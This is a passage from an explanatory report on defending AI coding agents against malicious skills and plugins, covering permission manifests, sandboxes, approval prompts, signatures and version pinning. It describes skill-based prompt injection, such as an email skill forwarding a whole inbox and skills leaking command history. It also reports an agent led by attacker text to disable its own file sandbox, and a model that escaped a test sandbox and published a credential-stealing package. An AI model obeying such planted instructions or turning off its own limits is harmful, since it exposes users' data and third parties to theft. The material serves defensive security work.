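SkillGuard reduced successful attacks from 108 to 58 out of 300. With it, Codex completed a fifth fewer tasks, probably because some manifests omitted a permission the work required. The agents also used about a quarter more tokens.

Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill needed. One planted instruction made an email skill forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and SkillGuard could not distinguish this from the emails the skill was meant to send. Another made the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it was supposed to edit. Pan and colleagues suggest listing the web addresses each skill may contact. That would stop some thefts, but the forwarded mail would still go out through the approved email service, so a rule would have to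 cover recipients too.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, after examining the clean version of each skill. On a marketplace, the attacker would write the manifest and could declare the permission to send data. The results therefore apply best to a skill that someone reviewed before an attacker altered it. A manifest would still help a careful user, who might wonder why a text-formatting tool needs network access.

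*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a similar limit mathematically. It defines a capability as a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is a type of resource, such as files, and *ℓ* is a level of access, such as reading. Each action requires a certain capability, and a sandboxed skill cannot reach any resource outside the set its manifest declares, so even a perfect implementation would enforce only what the skill's author declared.

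### Permissions that depend on the request

A skill may need a permission for one request and not for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, which records and charts a user's work sessions. If the user asks for last week's chart, the agent only has to read the records and draw the chart. But the skill also contained instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect and send out network settings and the user's command history.

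SkillScope treats an action as excessive if the user's request does not authorise it or the task does not need it. To test for need, it runs the skill again without the action and checks whether the agent still takes the essential steps and achieves the user's goal. It flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) for at least one excessive action. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 94% of the flagged skills had taken one. The flagged skills are not necessarily malicious, because careless authors also write skills that take excessive actions.

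SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only when a request calls for it. In a test on 95 skills, this cut excessive actions, counted per task, from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the actions instead.

SkillScope's weakness is enforcement, because it often relies on the model to follow a new condition written as a sentence in SKILL.md. Wu and colleagues report that agents sometimes missed the condition when the surrounding text was complicated. The test also covered only excessive actions SkillScope had already found. SkillGuard can block a call regardless of the model's output, but it has less information about what the user asked for, so the two systems could complement each other.

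### Sandboxes and credentials

An operating system can enforce a sandbox without understanding a skill's instructions. If the sandbox stops a script from opening the folder that holds the user's keys, the script stays blocked even when the skill persuades the agent to run it. But agents do not always run skills in a sandbox. Red Hat (2026) warns that components of a Claude Code plug-in run without one and inherit all the user's permissions. A skill can start a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, so a user who trusts the skill may also be trusting the other three.

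Users can add their own protection by running the whole agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends this and advises against giving agents direct access to long-lived tokens or cloud credentials. If a task needs a key, a program outside the container can hold it and attach it to approved requests, so a skill's script never has access to the key. The script could still misuse those requests, but it could not steal the key for later use.

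Network limits work similarly, and one blocked the PowerPoint backup attack in Claude's web interface. The limit must also cover the agent's own tools. Otherwise, even if a sandboxed script can't reach the internet, the agent could follow the same skill and send the file with its browser.

Sandboxes can fail too. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found that malicious projects could make six coding assistants reach outside their permitted folders. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it. An agent should not be able to change its own limits, but text from an attacker could lead the agent in DeepSeek's software to turn off its file sandbox without approval, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026).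 DeepSeek has released a fix.

A failed sandbox can also harm people outside it. Trent recounts a security test by Anthropic in which the isolation failed and Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet. The model mistook it for part of the simulation and published a software package that stole credentials. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. No attacker was involved, so vetting skills would not have prevented this.

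### Loading a skill in a sub-agent

An agent can hand a skill to a sub-agent, a second agent that works on one task and reports back. In Claude Code, a skill whose header contains "context: fork" runs this way. The sub-agent receives the skill's text as its prompt but not the user's earlier conversation, so it cannot leak private details from that conversation. By default, it runs in the background, with a smaller set of tools.

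Running a skill in a sub-agent protects the main conversation better than it protects the computer, because the sub-agent can still edit the user's files. If it works in the background, Claude Code's undo command may not reverse those edits, and the user needs another copy of the files to restore them. A malicious skill could also influence the main agent through the report that the sub-agent returns to the main conversation.

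As with disallowed-tools, the skill's author decides whether to use the setting. For it to improve security, a user or company would have to impose it on skills by strangers and choose a sub-agent type without web or shell access, because a sub-agent with all the main agent's tools and keys could do nearly as much damage as the main agent.

### Approval prompts

When no rule covers an action, an agent can ask the user. Claude Code's prompt shows the action Claude is about to take, and for some types of tool the user can choose "Yes, don't ask again", as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains. The software will enforce a refusal, but the user must recognise which actions to refuse.

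Anthropic's study of paid testers showed that people are not very good at this. The option to stop asking causes a different problem, since it let the PowerPoint backup script run without a second prompt. Pan and colleagues approved every declared request in their tests of SkillGuard. They called the results a lower bound on its protection because a real user might refuse some requests. If users approve almost everything, their actual protection may be close to that bound.

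Approving a prompt about a whole project requires even more trust. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a copied project could run code outside any sandbox after one keypress at such a prompt, or without any keypress on automated build machines.

The classifier that Anthropic uses in Claude Code's auto mode is not affected by fatigue, but it can make mistakes. Permission prompts are more useful when they are specific. Most developers can answer "Publish this version to example.com?", whereas a long shell command can be hard to judge.

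### Signatures and proof of origin

Many malicious skills imitate a trusted author's work, and a digital signature can expose the imitation. The author signs the package with a secret key, and the user's software checks that the signature is the author's and that the package hasn't changed since. Records of origin serve a similar purpose by linking a package to its publisher and source code. Since August 2026, ClawHub installs have included the publisher, version, source and scan result, according to OpenClaw's *Get started*.

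Such a record would have shown that the fake ponytail skill in the TrojanPony campaign came from a different publisher, but only to a user who knew who the real publisher was. For the legitimate projects that the same attacker hijacked, a signature would have helped only if the developer had kept the signing key out of the attacker's reach.

A valid signature is not evidence that a skill's author is honest. Whoever wrote money-radar, the skill that recommended financial products through referral links, could have signed it truthfully. Signatures do make it harder to impersonate a trusted author, and they help a marketplace ban people with a bad reputation more reliably.

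### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

An author can change a skill after a reviewer approves it. Version pinning ties the install to the version that was reviewed. Projects on GitHub use a program called Git, which gives each saved version a 40-character identifier called a commit hash. Git calculates the hash from the version's contents, so changing even one character produces a different hash. The marketplace records the hash of the reviewed version, and the agent should install only the code that matches it.

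Pinning would have protected people who had installed the harmless first versions of the cloned skills on skills.sh. However, users with pinned skills do not get security fixes until someone reviews the new version and changes the pin. Red Hat warns that without a pin, anyone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever code is in the project's main branch at that moment.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw in how four major coding agents handled pinned plugin versions. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but did not check that the installed code matched it. Even if the marketplace's review had been perfect, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

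Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could also have replaced a harmless plugin that people were already using. Trent reports that AIR built working demonstrations in May and told the companies in June.

The agent needs only a small fix, which is to compare the hash of the downloaded code with the pin and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026), in an article also titled *Plugin4Shell*, reports that Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released one for Copilot by 21 September. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program, and directed users to its newer agent, Antigravity. AIR points out that no marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update the agent itself.

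Even a correct pin covers only the files the agent installs, not a linked page like the one AIR replaced in its brand-landingpage experiment. An author can reduce this risk by copying the documentation into the skill, where the pin covers it, although the copy may go out of date. Otherwise, the user has to block the skill from fetching pages or trust whoever controls them.

### A text-formatting skill and a deployment skill

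How much these protections help depends on what a skill needs. The table applies the strictest practical limits to two kinds of skill.

| | Text-formatting skill | Deployment skill |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One document | The project's source code |
| Network | None | The hosting company's servers |
| Secrets | None | A key that can publish the site |
| Harm still possible | Changes to the document | Malicious code on the live site |

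As a test, Trail of Bits built a formatting skill with harmless instructions and a bundled program that could also read environment variables, the settings where developers often keep access keys. In a sandbox with no keys and no network access, the program would have had no keys to steal and no way to send data out. These limits work even if every scanner has passed the skill and the user doesn't know the author.

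A malicious formatting skill could still alter the document, for example by changing a figure in a contract. The user can catch this by comparing the result with the original, since a formatting tool should change very little. The user should keep the original where the skill cannot overwrite it.

A skill that deploys websites needs almost all the access an attacker wants. A key that works for one site and expires within an hour would protect the user's other sites and prevent the attacker from returning the next day. Limiting which servers the skill can contact would stop it from sending the source code to a stranger's server. But an attacker could still add a program to the site that steals visitors' passwords and publish it to the correct server with the correct key, all within the skill's permissions.

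An approval prompt before publication would help only if the user could find the added program among all the files in the new version. Claude Code can also prevent Claude from running the skill unless the user asks, but this doesn't control what the skill deploys. The user therefore has to trust the author, have someone trustworthy read the skill and pin that version, or write the skill themselves. Hoppe recommends the last option as the best protection, and it is realistic here because Anthropic's example has only three steps.

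### Open marketplaces and curated lists

Trail of Bits recommends curated lists over public marketplaces and advises organisations to pin versions and control who can add or update a skill. It publishes a curated collection. Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins their employees can use.

Open marketplaces also have advantages. Someone with an unusual need can find a skill that no curator would have considered, and an unknown author can publish without permission from a large company. Outsiders can inspect the skills, which is how Koi audited everything on ClawHub and exposed ClawHavoc. A private list gets no such scrutiny, and one careless curator can approve a bad skill for a whole company.

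An open marketplace can also set rules that place little burden on honest authors. ClawHub accepts only certain file types and rejects compiled programs and archives, which are hard to inspect. Trail of Bits thinks this prevents many attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do.

Reading every submission would take much more work. Between late March and late June 2026, ClawHub grew by about 338 listings a day. If a careful reading took 20 minutes, the new listings would occupy 14 reviewers for eight hours every day, not counting updates. A company that needs 50 skills could read them all in about 17 hours.

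The choice of marketplace also determines who bears the burden of security. An open marketplace makes publishing easy by leaving much of the checking to users, and those who check badly may lose passwords or money. Some losses fall on people who never chose a skill, such as visitors to a hijacked website. With a curated list, the employer pays for reviewers, employees wait for approval, and new authors find it harder to reach users. People who write their own skills have to spend time on them.

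A reasonable compromise is to allow skills from open marketplaces when they can run without secrets or network access, and to require a trusted author and a reviewed, pinned version for skills that need either. Companies can enforce this rule through their own settings. Most individuals have nobody to do this for them, so they depend on their agent's default limits.
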